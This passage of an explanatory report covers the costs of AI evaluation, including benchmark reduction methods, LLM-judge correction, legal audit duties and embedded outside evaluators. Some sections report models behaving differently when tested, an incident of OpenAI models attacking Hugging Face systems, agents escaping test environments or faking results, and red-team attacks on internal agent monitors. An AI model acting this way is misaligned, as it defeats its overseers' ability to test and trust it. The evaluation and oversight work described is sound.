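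Skipping repeats is reasonable for comparing averages over many different tasks, but not for measuring reliability.

Outside researchers would like to run some of the benchmarks that are most expensive to repeat. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* skipped one combination of model and benchmark because a single pass would have cost about $20,000. Hugging Face calculates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three repeats each, would cost more than $150,000.

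### Evaluation compared with training

Hugging Face argues that a credible evaluation can now cost more than training the model. Its clearest example is The Well, a collection of 16 scientific datasets on subjects such as fluid flow and exploding stars. Training one small model on one dataset takes 12 hours on a GPU and costs about $30. The standard evaluation of a new design trains it on each of the 16 datasets at five learning rates, which control how quickly the model adjusts during training. Those 80 training runs take 960 GPU-hours and cost about $2,400.

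The evaluation consists of training runs and costs 80 times as much as a single one. A scientist who only wanted a model of fluid flow would still have to try several learning rates, so five runs would be a fairer basis for comparison, which would make the ratio 16. Someone proposing a new design, though, would have to pay the full $2,400.

In a second example, the Pythia project released 154 saved versions of each of 16 small language models, taken at different points in training, so that researchers could study how abilities develop. Testing all 2,464 versions can cost more than the training itself, according to Perlitz and colleagues, cited by Hugging Face. This comparison is a poor guide to an ordinary developer's costs, because they might test only a few versions of each model.

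The claim does not hold for frontier models, which Hugging Face estimates cost $50 million to $100 million to train. Even Li and colleagues' highest estimate for one evaluation pass, $30,581, is 0.06% of the lower figure. A developer's full spending on evaluation also includes staff, red teams and tests of unfinished versions. That spending may be large, but the high price of one benchmark run does not show that the total exceeds the cost of training.

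The supermarket chain doesn't train a model, so it would do better to compare the cost of testing the assistant with the cost of running it. If the assistant answers 10,000 messages a week at $0.15 each, the model charges are $1,500 a week. Running the 500 questions costs $266, less than a fifth of that, and human review costs $750, or half.

### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

Lower token prices may not make an evaluation less expensive, because the cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and newer models often use more tokens. Anthropic charges $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $4 for Opus 5.5, a drop of 73%. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release.

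Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that, at maximum effort, Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens per task than its predecessor and took about three times as many turns in agent work. Without a promotional price, it would cost more per task than Opus 4.8, which is in Anthropic's more expensive range. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that Opus 5 averaged 103 turns per task on a set of office assignments, compared with 55 for Opus 4.8.

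Token price and token use sometimes move in opposite directions. OpenAI doubled the token price between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the newer model used about 40% fewer tokens on the Intelligence Index, so its cost rose by only about 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

Whether testing gets cheaper depends mainly on what the tester keeps fixed. METR cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues which found that a given level of ability becomes much cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps requiring more spending. A company's token bill should therefore fall if it repeats the same questions on a model that is good enough, but may rise if it always tests the newest model on the hardest tasks.

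Both could happen to the chain. If token prices halved and nothing else changed, its 1,500 runs would cost $133 instead of $266, but the combined cost of runs and review would fall by only 13%, from $1,016 to $883, because the reviewers would still cost $750. If the chain also turned the assistant into an agent that takes ten steps to check the applicant database, policies and shift calendars, and the history grew as in the earlier example, the input for one run would cost about $0.48 even at the lower price, nearly five times the current $0.10.

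## How to make evaluation cheaper, and what is lost

The supermarket chain can cut its testing bill by asking fewer questions, ending runs early, dropping weak candidates sooner, having people score fewer answers, or reusing published results. Researchers have measured the savings mostly on benchmarks, usually by checking whether the cheaper test still ranks systems correctly. A test that ranks systems correctly can still miss faults that matter to the chain.

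### Questions that separate systems

If every model answers a question correctly, asking it again does little to show which model is better. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind exams such as the SAT, puts numbers on this. In a common version, the chance that a system answers a question correctly is

1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates weaker systems from stronger ones. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The table compares a system of ability −0.5 with one of ability 0.5.

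| Question | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Medium difficulty, high discrimination (b = 0, a = 3) | 18% | 82% |
| Medium difficulty, low discrimination (b = 0, a = 0.5) | 44% | 56% |
| Very easy, high discrimination (b = −3, a = 3) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Only the first question does much to tell the two apart.

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used a version of the formula with several kinds of ability to shrink MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100. Using published results for 395 models, they estimated each question's values from the older three-quarters. They grouped similar questions and kept one from each group. A new model's answers to those 100 questions give an estimate of its ability, from which the formula predicts how it would do on the rest. For the newest quarter of the models, the estimated score was within about 2 points of the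 full score on average.

For a model that scores between 60% and 80%, a random sample of 100 questions would give a score that is off by 3 to 4 points on average. 100 carefully selected questions are as precise as roughly 250 to 400 random ones. The rest of the 140-fold reduction comes from accepting a less precise score.

The method depends on new models resembling old ones. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for a model that fails simple questions but answers complicated ones, or after a rapid jump in ability. They advise updating the selection periodically. The method also needs past results, and the chain doesn't have results from hundreds of assistants on its own 500 questions.

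An earlier method, Flash-HELM, saves money by testing weak models less. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) first test each model on 20 examples. They stop if its provisional rank is clearly in the bottom tier. Otherwise they move on to 50 examples, then 200, 1,000 and finally the full set, so only the leading models get the whole test. For seven models not used to design the method, the ranks stayed close to those from the full benchmark, with up to 200 times less computing.

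Perlitz and colleagues also found that using fewer examples from each scenario hardly changed HELM's ranking, but choosing different scenarios could easily change it. By the same logic, the chain should cut some questions from every topic rather than drop a whole topic such as work permits.

### Agent tasks of middling difficulty

The savings are much smaller for agent benchmarks, which have far fewer tasks to begin with. Hugging Face reports reductions of 2 to 3.5 times for these benchmarks, compared with 100 to 200 times for question sets.

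The agent figure comes from Ndzomga, who tested a rule that keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. In item response theory, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving it. This product is 0.25 for a task that 50% of agents solve and 0.21 for one that 30% or 70% solve, but only 0.09 for one that 10% solve.

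The study covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga always chose the tasks without using results from the agents under test, then compared the agents' ranking on those tasks with their ranking on the full benchmark. In harder versions of the experiment, the agents under test used a scaffold that none of the earlier agents had used, or joined the leaderboard after all of them. The table shows five of the benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

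| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | Rank correlation | Random subset, average | Random subset, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 82 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| tau-bench (airline service) | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Online Mind2Web (web tasks) | 300 | 95 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

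The rule failed on SciCode, where only four tasks were in the band. On the other seven benchmarks, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. A random subset did as well as the rule on Terminal-Bench, but on several of the others the rule did better on average and avoided the worst random draws.

The reduced set predicted absolute scores much less accurately than rankings. When the new agent came with an unfamiliar scaffold, the set explained only 65% of the variation in full scores, even with the best selection method for each benchmark. The chain could use such a set to learn which of two suppliers' agents is better, but not what share of requests either would complete.

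The rule also requires full benchmark results from earlier agents. Ndzomga puts the minimum at five to ten agents, and closer to fifteen for a stable selection. A large jump in ability can make the medium-difficulty tasks easy, and someone then has to run the whole benchmark again and choose a new set.

### Ending a run when the outcome looks clear

Shi and colleagues try to make each task cheaper by ending each run early, rather than by choosing fewer tasks. In one of their examples, a programming agent corrected a single faulty line at step 23 and kept checking its work until step 45. Stopping after the correction would have given the same result at about half the cost.

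The EarlyEval software learns from more than 21,000 past runs with known outcomes. After every step of a new run, it analyzes the task text, the tool results, and what the agent has done so far, including its edits, errors and repeated actions. One classifier estimates the chance that the run will succeed, and another estimates the chance that it will fail. When either estimate reaches a threshold, the software stops the run and records the predicted outcome as the result. The classifiers are small enough to add almost nothing to the cost.

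Shi and colleagues tested each agent with classifiers that had never seen it. These are the results for 16 agents on SWE-bench Verified.

| Confidence needed to stop | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63% | 82% | 4.1 points |
| 90% | 43% | 55% | 2.3 points |
| 95% | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| 97% | 17% | 22% | 0.6 points |

At the 95% setting, 13 of the 16 agents kept their exact rank. On two other benchmarks, the recommended settings saved 18% to 25% of steps, with an average error of about 1 to 2 points. Shi and colleagues chose those settings after seeing the results, so a new user may get somewhat worse results.

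The method works less well on unfamiliar scaffolds. At the 90% setting on Terminal-Bench, it saved 25% of steps when the classifiers had not been trained on the agent's model, but only 7% when they had not been trained on its scaffold. Early stopping can also lower the scores of good agents. With only the failure classifier, the three leading agents on Terminal-Bench lost between 1.2 and 4.6 points, presumably because some of the stopped runs would have recovered. Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping for the many comparisons a team makes during development, and full runs for any score it publishes.

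A team could combine early stopping with Ndzomga's filter, but the savings may not multiply, because the outcomes of tasks that about half of agents solve are probably the hardest to predict.

### Spending a fixed budget on the best candidates

A buyer who wants one good agent does not need accurate scores for the bad ones. Suppose the chain is comparing eight models for its assistant. Asking each model all 500 questions takes 4,000 runs. The chain could instead ask all eight 50 questions, ask the best four another 100, and ask the best two another 200. Each round takes 400 runs, so the total is 1,200. The two finalists answer 350 questions each, while the first four eliminated answer only 50 each.

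This method is called successive halving. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, tested it on stored results from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spending the same amount of money on each surviving agent in a round instead of giving each the same number of tasks. Their main case had 34 sets of results on 48 software problems, and the full evaluation cost about $5,400. Successive halving made an acceptable choice 80% of the time after spending $354, or 6.6% of the full cost. Testing every agent on randomly chosen tasks cost $756 to reach the same success rate.

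An agent counts as "acceptable" if it fits the buyer's spending limit and its accuracy is not statistically distinguishable from that of the best agent within the limit. This standard is lenient because large differences can go undetected when there are few tasks. If two agents disagree on m tasks and the same one is right every time, the exact test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)^m, which first falls below 0.05 at m = 6. On 48 tasks, the gap must be at least 6/48, or 12.5 points, to be significant. One agent that cost $34 to run was acceptable although it trailed the $171 leader by 14.6 points. On SciCode, no two agents were distinguishable, so any agent within the spending limit was acceptable.

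In the same study, successive halving with a quarter of the full budget chose agents that were on average 1.4 points less accurate than the best affordable one, and it found the best one 60% of the time. That is good value for most buyers. However, the simulation assumed that testers knew the cost of each task before running it. Without that knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest method on only four of the seven benchmarks, instead of being cheapest on six and tied on the seventh.

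Srinivasan and Menzies also found that a buyer who estimated running costs from the middling tasks alone would come out about 20% too low, because hard software problems cost $4.38 per attempt and middling ones $2.59. Keeping a small random sample of tasks just for measuring cost largely removed this error on the software problems.

### Simple checks, a small judge, then people

Scoring can also start with the cheapest method and use more expensive ones only where needed. Software can check closing dates and rates of pay, a small model judge can score free text, and recruiters can read the answers that remain in doubt. Checking with software first saves the chain very little, because its model judge costs less than 3 cents per answer. If software settled 600 of the 1,500 answers, the judging bill would fall by about $17. The larger saving comes from needing fewer verdicts from recruiters,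 who cost $5 per answer.

A cheaper scoring method may also measure something different. According to Hugging Face, the version of PaperBench that does not run the agents' code cuts the cost of grading from $66 to $10 per paper. This version may give credit to a program that looks right but crashes.

Model judges make consistent mistakes too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment that kept a system's answers fixed and changed only the sample verdicts in the judge's instructions. When most of the samples accepted the answer, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, and measured accuracy rose by as much as 26.8 points. Using mostly rejections had no comparable effect. Balancing the samples removed the inflation, but the judge's verdicts on individual answers remained unreliable.

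### Correcting a judge with a few human verdicts

You can measure a consistent bias and subtract it. Suppose the judge scores 1,500 different conversations from the chain's live traffic, and recruiters also score 150 of them, chosen at random. The judge passes 86% of the other 1,350. Among the 150, it passes 15 answers that the recruiters fail and fails 3 that they pass, so it overstates the pass rate by (15 − 3)/150, or 8 points. The corrected estimate is 78%.

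This is prediction-powered inference, which treats the judge's verdicts as predictions of what people would say. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance. The first term below comes from the judge's verdicts and the second from the human sample, where the judge and the recruiters disagreed on 12% of answers:

1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14/1,350 + (0.12 − 0.08²)/150) ≈ 5.7 points

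| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 86% | 1.9 points |
| Recruiters alone, 150 answers | 78% | 6.6 points |
| Judge corrected by recruiters | 78% | 5.7 points |
| The same, with the best weight on the judge | 78% | 5.4 points |

The judge alone gives the narrowest range, but that range is centered on the wrong number. The correction removes this bias and gives a slightly narrower range than the recruiters' verdicts alone. In the last row, the chain relies on the judge's verdicts only to the extent that they track the recruiters', which also protects the estimate if the judge is very poor.

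Chen and colleagues compared this approach with an older one from medical testing, which estimates how often the judge passes good answers and fails bad ones, then uses those rates to work out the true share of good answers. They proved that the older method has a larger variance in large samples. In the chain's example, the older method's margin of error would be about 9 points, wider than if the chain ignored the judge altogether.

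The chain's judge agrees with recruiters on 88% of answers, but it adds only as much precision as about 80 extra human verdicts. Because most answers pass, a judge can agree often and still be poor at spotting the bad ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests squaring the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. A judge is worth using at 0.4 or more and too poor to use below 0.2. This judge scores 0.39. If it made only 6 mistakes in 150, the margin would fall to about 3.9 points, which would otherwise take more than 400 human verdicts.

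Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge's scores closely match people's. If a judge gives longer answers higher scores and a new version of the assistant writes longer ones, thousands of cheap verdicts will make a false improvement look very certain. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to make the correction.

The 150 conversations must be a random sample. If recruiters see only answers that the judge marks as doubtful, they will find more mistakes than usual, and the correction will be wrong for ordinary answers. The chain can still send recruiters difficult answers, but only in addition to the random sample. Even a random sample gives little information about small groups. If 2% of applicants mix English and Polish, only about three of the 150 conversations will come from them, and the judge could be badly wrong about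 that group without anyone noticing.

### Reusing published results

The cheapest way to get an evaluation result is to reuse one that someone else has already paid for. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and public repository for evaluation results. Each record lists who ran the test, the model and the settings, and can include every question and answer. Software converts results from three widely used testing programs into this format. By May 2026, the repository held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Repeating those runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, by the paper's conservative estimate.

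Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shrinking benchmarks combined. This is doubtful for agent benchmarks, since reuse would halve the cost and Ndzomga's filter saves about as much. The claim is more plausible for benchmarks that require training models from scratch, because there is no general method for shrinking them.

Missing details limit how far people can trust old results. In the repository, 98% of rows don't record which service or software ran the model. LLaMA 65B, an older model, has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference came from the testing software. When Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 benchmarks on three models, one benchmark selected different examples under the same settings because the order of rows in its data had changed. For another benchmark, the official records for one family of models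 contained only empty answers.

The chain can use the repository to narrow down a list of models, but nobody has published results for its own assistant. If it shared its private questions, they could end up in the training data of the next model it wants to test. Shared results help the other methods, because Maia Polo and colleagues' selection method and EarlyEval both depend on detailed records of past runs.

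### Rare faults, small groups and new failures

A test that ranks systems correctly may be poor at finding faults. Suppose an update breaks the assistant's answers to 5 of the chain's 500 questions. A random subset of 100 has a 33% chance of containing none of those 5. Choosing questions of medium difficulty could be worse than choosing at random, because it removes the questions that every earlier version answered correctly, and a regression test needs those.

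Fairness audits and stress tests lose even more. With a fifth of the data, the earlier audit of 200 men and 100 women would have 40 men and 20 women. The standard error of the gap between their pass rates would grow from 5.4 to about 12 points, so the observed 10-point gap would be almost no evidence of a real difference. If 60 stress trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 5%, compared with 1% for 300 trials. When EarlyEval stops a run at step 23, evaluators also miss anything the agent would have done at step 40, such as deleting a file it had no reason to touch. None of the savings in the studies above came from tests of this kind.

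Any method that learns from past systems may also miss new kinds of failure. Questions on which old models all scored alike may separate new ones, and the old runs used to train a classifier contain no examples of a new fault.

Defenders of cheap tests reply that such tests do not have to replace full ones. Ndzomga recommends using small sets for routine comparisons and running the full benchmark at the start, after large jumps in ability, and occasionally in between to check that the small set still produces the right ranking. For the chain, asking 100 questions once each would cost about $18, plus $100 for a recruiter to read 20 of the answers. Doing this weekly and running the full $1,016 test every three months would cost about $10,200 a year, compared with about $53,000 for running the full test every week.

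The weekly test would catch a sharp drop in performance but not a slight one. The chain could improve the test by dividing the 500 questions into five sets and using a different set each week. Every question would then come up within five weeks, so the test would reveal any fault that consistently broke even one of them in that time. Weekly averages would be harder to compare because some sets would be easier than others, so the chain should compare each result with the previous one for the same question.

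The chain can also combine small samples for the other tests. Sixty surge trials a week can be pooled into a sample of 300 after five weeks, as long as the assistant has not changed in the meantime. If it changes every two weeks, the chain has to run a large test at once or accept a weaker conclusion.

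## Tests required by law and tests by outside evaluators

So far, the supermarket chain has chosen its own tests, scored them itself and decided how often to repeat them. Some laws take away part of that choice. New York City's law, for example, requires a yearly bias audit. Some AI developers have also begun to let outsiders test their models from inside the company. Both arrangements add costs beyond the charge for tokens.

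### Testing, documenting and checking

Published figures for "compliance" often combine the costs of doing a test, documenting it, and paying someone independent to check it. For example, an employee might spend 12 hours at $50 an hour writing up the chain's 500-question evaluation, and an outside reviewer might then spend three days on it at an invented rate of $1,200 a day.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount | What makes it grow |
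|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1,500 runs and 150 human reviews | $1,016 | More questions, groups or repeats |
| Documentation | 12 × $50 | $600 | More changes to the assistant |
| Independent check | 3 × $1,200 | $3,600 | A wider scope or slower access |
| Total | | $5,216 | |

The independent check makes up about 70% of the total, so halving token prices would save less than 3%.

The cost of a law includes only the spending it adds. If the chain would have run and recorded this test anyway, a new audit requirement adds $3,600, while a law that requires the test but lets the chain check its own work might add nothing.

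### Four recurring duties

| Duty | Who must act | How often | Does it name a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Throughout the system's life | No, the provider writes a monitoring plan |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Every year from 2028 | Largely left to the developer |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies that use high-impact AI | Continuously, with periodic human review | No |
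| US bank guidance on model risk | Banks, mainly larger ones | Depends on the model's risk | No, though it describes kinds of check |

Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is on the EU AI Act's high-risk list. Its provider must collect and analyse data on the software's performance for as long as it is in use. The chain bought its model, but it built the assistant and runs it under its own name, so it would probably count as both a provider and a deployer under the Act. As a deployer, it must also keep the assistant's logs for at least six months.

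The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but doesn't set a pass mark. Providers of recruitment software assess their own compliance and reassess it after any substantial modification. The chain would therefore have to pay for testing and documentation but not for an outside auditor.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

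SB 315 applies to the companies that train the largest models, so it would not cover the chain. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of such companies. The law resembles California's, under which developers write and publish their own safety frameworks. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, but a developer can easily comply with a weak one.

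In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, then monitor it for worse performance and harmful effects. AI is high-impact if an agency bases decisions on it that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model may test it by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. The chain can test its developer's model only in this way. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing US law on performance measurement, evidence-based policy and procurement already gives agencies the authority to evaluate AI more rigorously and continuously.

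Banks have the longest experience of this kind of work. In guidance from 2011, US regulators asked them to review each model at least once a year. In April 2026, regulators replaced it with guidance that ties the frequency of review to a model's risk and importance, and that does not cover generative AI. Large banks usually have their own validation teams, separate from the people who build the models. For a bank with hundreds of models, an in-house team costs less than an outside auditor, but its members still work for the bank.

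None of the four duties fixes a calculation the way New York's impact ratio does. A fixed calculation makes companies easier to compare, but it can miss the harm, as the city's median rule can. An open duty lets the chain test what matters for its own applicants, but it also lets a less careful company choose tests it expects to pass.

### What officials expected the EU rules to cost

In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies (a think tank) and two consultancies estimated the costs of the proposed AI Act. They assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop.

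| Requirement | Cost per high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of the assumed development cost. Only the first row mainly covers testing, while the third and fourth rows, about 27% of the total, cover paperwork. The Commission's own summary gave lower figures of €6,000 to €7,000 for the supplier, another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, and €5,000 to €8,000 a year for human oversight by the user.

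The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, used the study to predict that the proposal would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also estimated that a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. Most of that was for a quality management system, a set of company-wide procedures for building and checking products. The study had estimated that this would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain.

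The study's researchers replied that its figures applied only to high-risk systems, and applied in full only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. A company that already does 60% of the work would pay about €11,700 extra per system instead of €29,277, and one that already has a quality management system would not have to set one up. The critics' figure is a reasonable worst case for a small company that starts from nothing, but it is a poor guide to the average cost.

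The percentage may be too low for a company like the chain, which buys its model. If the assistant cost €40,000 to build and the required work took just as long, the overhead would be 73%. The estimates also predate products built on large language models, so they are useful mainly as a list of what to count.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Brundage (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Developers choose which tests to publish, and they have a commercial interest in the results. They also have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions.

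Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers, and its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why access at that stage is too late.

- A developer may use a model internally long before the public can, and some of the most serious risks arise then.
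- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model.
- A model may recognise a test and behave differently.

Apollo gives the example of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that the problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it.

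This is a strong argument for giving evaluators access to training and internal use, where the worst accidents may happen. It is less relevant to the chain's daily problems, such as whether the recruitment assistant gives the right closing date, because an evaluator can spend months looking for signs that a model would sabotage its developer without testing for them.

### What an investigation costs

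Finding out why an AI agent misbehaved can cost far more than the three-day check of the chain's assistant, because the behaviour may be rare. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, investigators need about 3,000 runs, by the rule of three, to be fairly sure of seeing the behaviour at least once. At $100 per run, roughly the cost of each long task that GPT-6 Astra solved, those runs would cost $300,000. Investigators then have to repeat the search under other conditions to find the cause.

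The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, but it proposes deep investigations only for the worst incidents. One $300,000 search for each of the 44 would cost about $13 million, nearly a fifth of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026.

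Smaller exercises can be useful too. In March 2026, one METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities. METR carried out that exercise with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The first exercise took three person-weeks and the second took six.

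### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced its first METR team on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo, METR, the research organisation Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

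| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, data, records and staff, according to the assessment |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Apollo publishes two reports |
| Company's control | No veto, but it can require redactions | It can request redactions of confidential information |

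Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions weaken its conclusions.

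A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal affects its conclusions, but readers would not learn what was withheld.

The other assessments differ widely. METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models to help monitor and debug training. It will publish findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

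Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to correct problems before assessors publish. This delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but for other findings it can mean that the public learns of a problem only after the company has released the model.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of partners. But the programme's access varies with the assessment, which falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. An evaluator with a fixed list of records can check a claim about those records, but may never learn of other records that contradict it.

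### Who pays the evaluators

METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies mainly on philanthropy and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It does use large amounts of free tokens. AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, has a similar policy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, but accepts API credits, which pay for the use of a developer's models, from six companies, including DeepMind.

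Free credits are less of a temptation than a fee, because an evaluator can't spend them on salaries. They still give the company some control, because an evaluator that needs $300,000 in credits for a search has to do a smaller one if the company offers $50,000.

Under an agreement with Anthropic, the consultancy Accenture will test models and their safeguards through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, that would be at least $400 million a year combined. The money is for building capacity, so it isn't a measure of what one evaluation costs.

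This agreement is hard to reconcile with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate. Faculty's staff may do excellent technical work, but Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude, and it makes money when its clients trust Claude.

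Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Brundage has suggested a common fund that the industry pays into. This would weaken the link between a company's payment and its evaluator's verdict if someone other than the companies decided how to distribute the money.

### Duplicated work and scarce staff

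An outside evaluator can check a company's own tests without repeating all of them, which partly answers critics' reasonable concern about paying for the same work twice. Suppose the chain's reviewer checks the scoring of its 1,500 recorded answers. If 5% of the verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 60 would contain at least one wrong verdict about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). At $5 an answer, checking the sample would cost $300.

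A sample of a company's tests cannot reveal a test that the company never thought to run. Outside evaluators contribute most when they look for something new, as METR did when it attacked the two monitoring systems. The open letter's signatories also want several organisations to cover different risks and to publish their disagreements. Some overlap is useful because two teams can disagree only about something they have both examined.

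The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar organisations feel "woefully under-resourced". They struggle to build benchmarks quickly enough, respond to developers' safety claims and carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request. New money helps, but good evaluators take years to train and can often earn more at the companies they evaluate. Yearly audits in Illinois will add to the demand for evaluators from 2028.

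### Dependence on the company

Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities* points out that outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access, timing and confidentiality terms, and that people often move between the two. Evaluators who want to be invited back therefore have a reason to soften their criticism. One reader of Gabriel Alfour's *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* replied that expertise is rare, so some movement of staff is inevitable, as it is between Wall Street and its regulators. The reader would rather see critics point to particular bad decisions, and considers evaluators' fear of losing API access a better objection.

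A company that can veto publication of an outside review does not always do so. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier agreement that allowed Anthropic to veto publication. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic let it appear without redactions, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept all its conclusions. This is encouraging, but one review can't show what a company would do about a finding that threatened a major release.

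*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, so the company now has less power to suppress a report. It could still end the arrangement. A law requiring audits would remove that option, although a company that picks its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

### Access without usable evidence

METR had better access for an assessment in November than Jurkovic and colleagues had for their October review, but it could publish less of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could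 help other developers move faster.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report only | High access to non-public information |
| Could Anthropic veto publication? | Yes | No |
| Redactions | None | Most of the key evidence |

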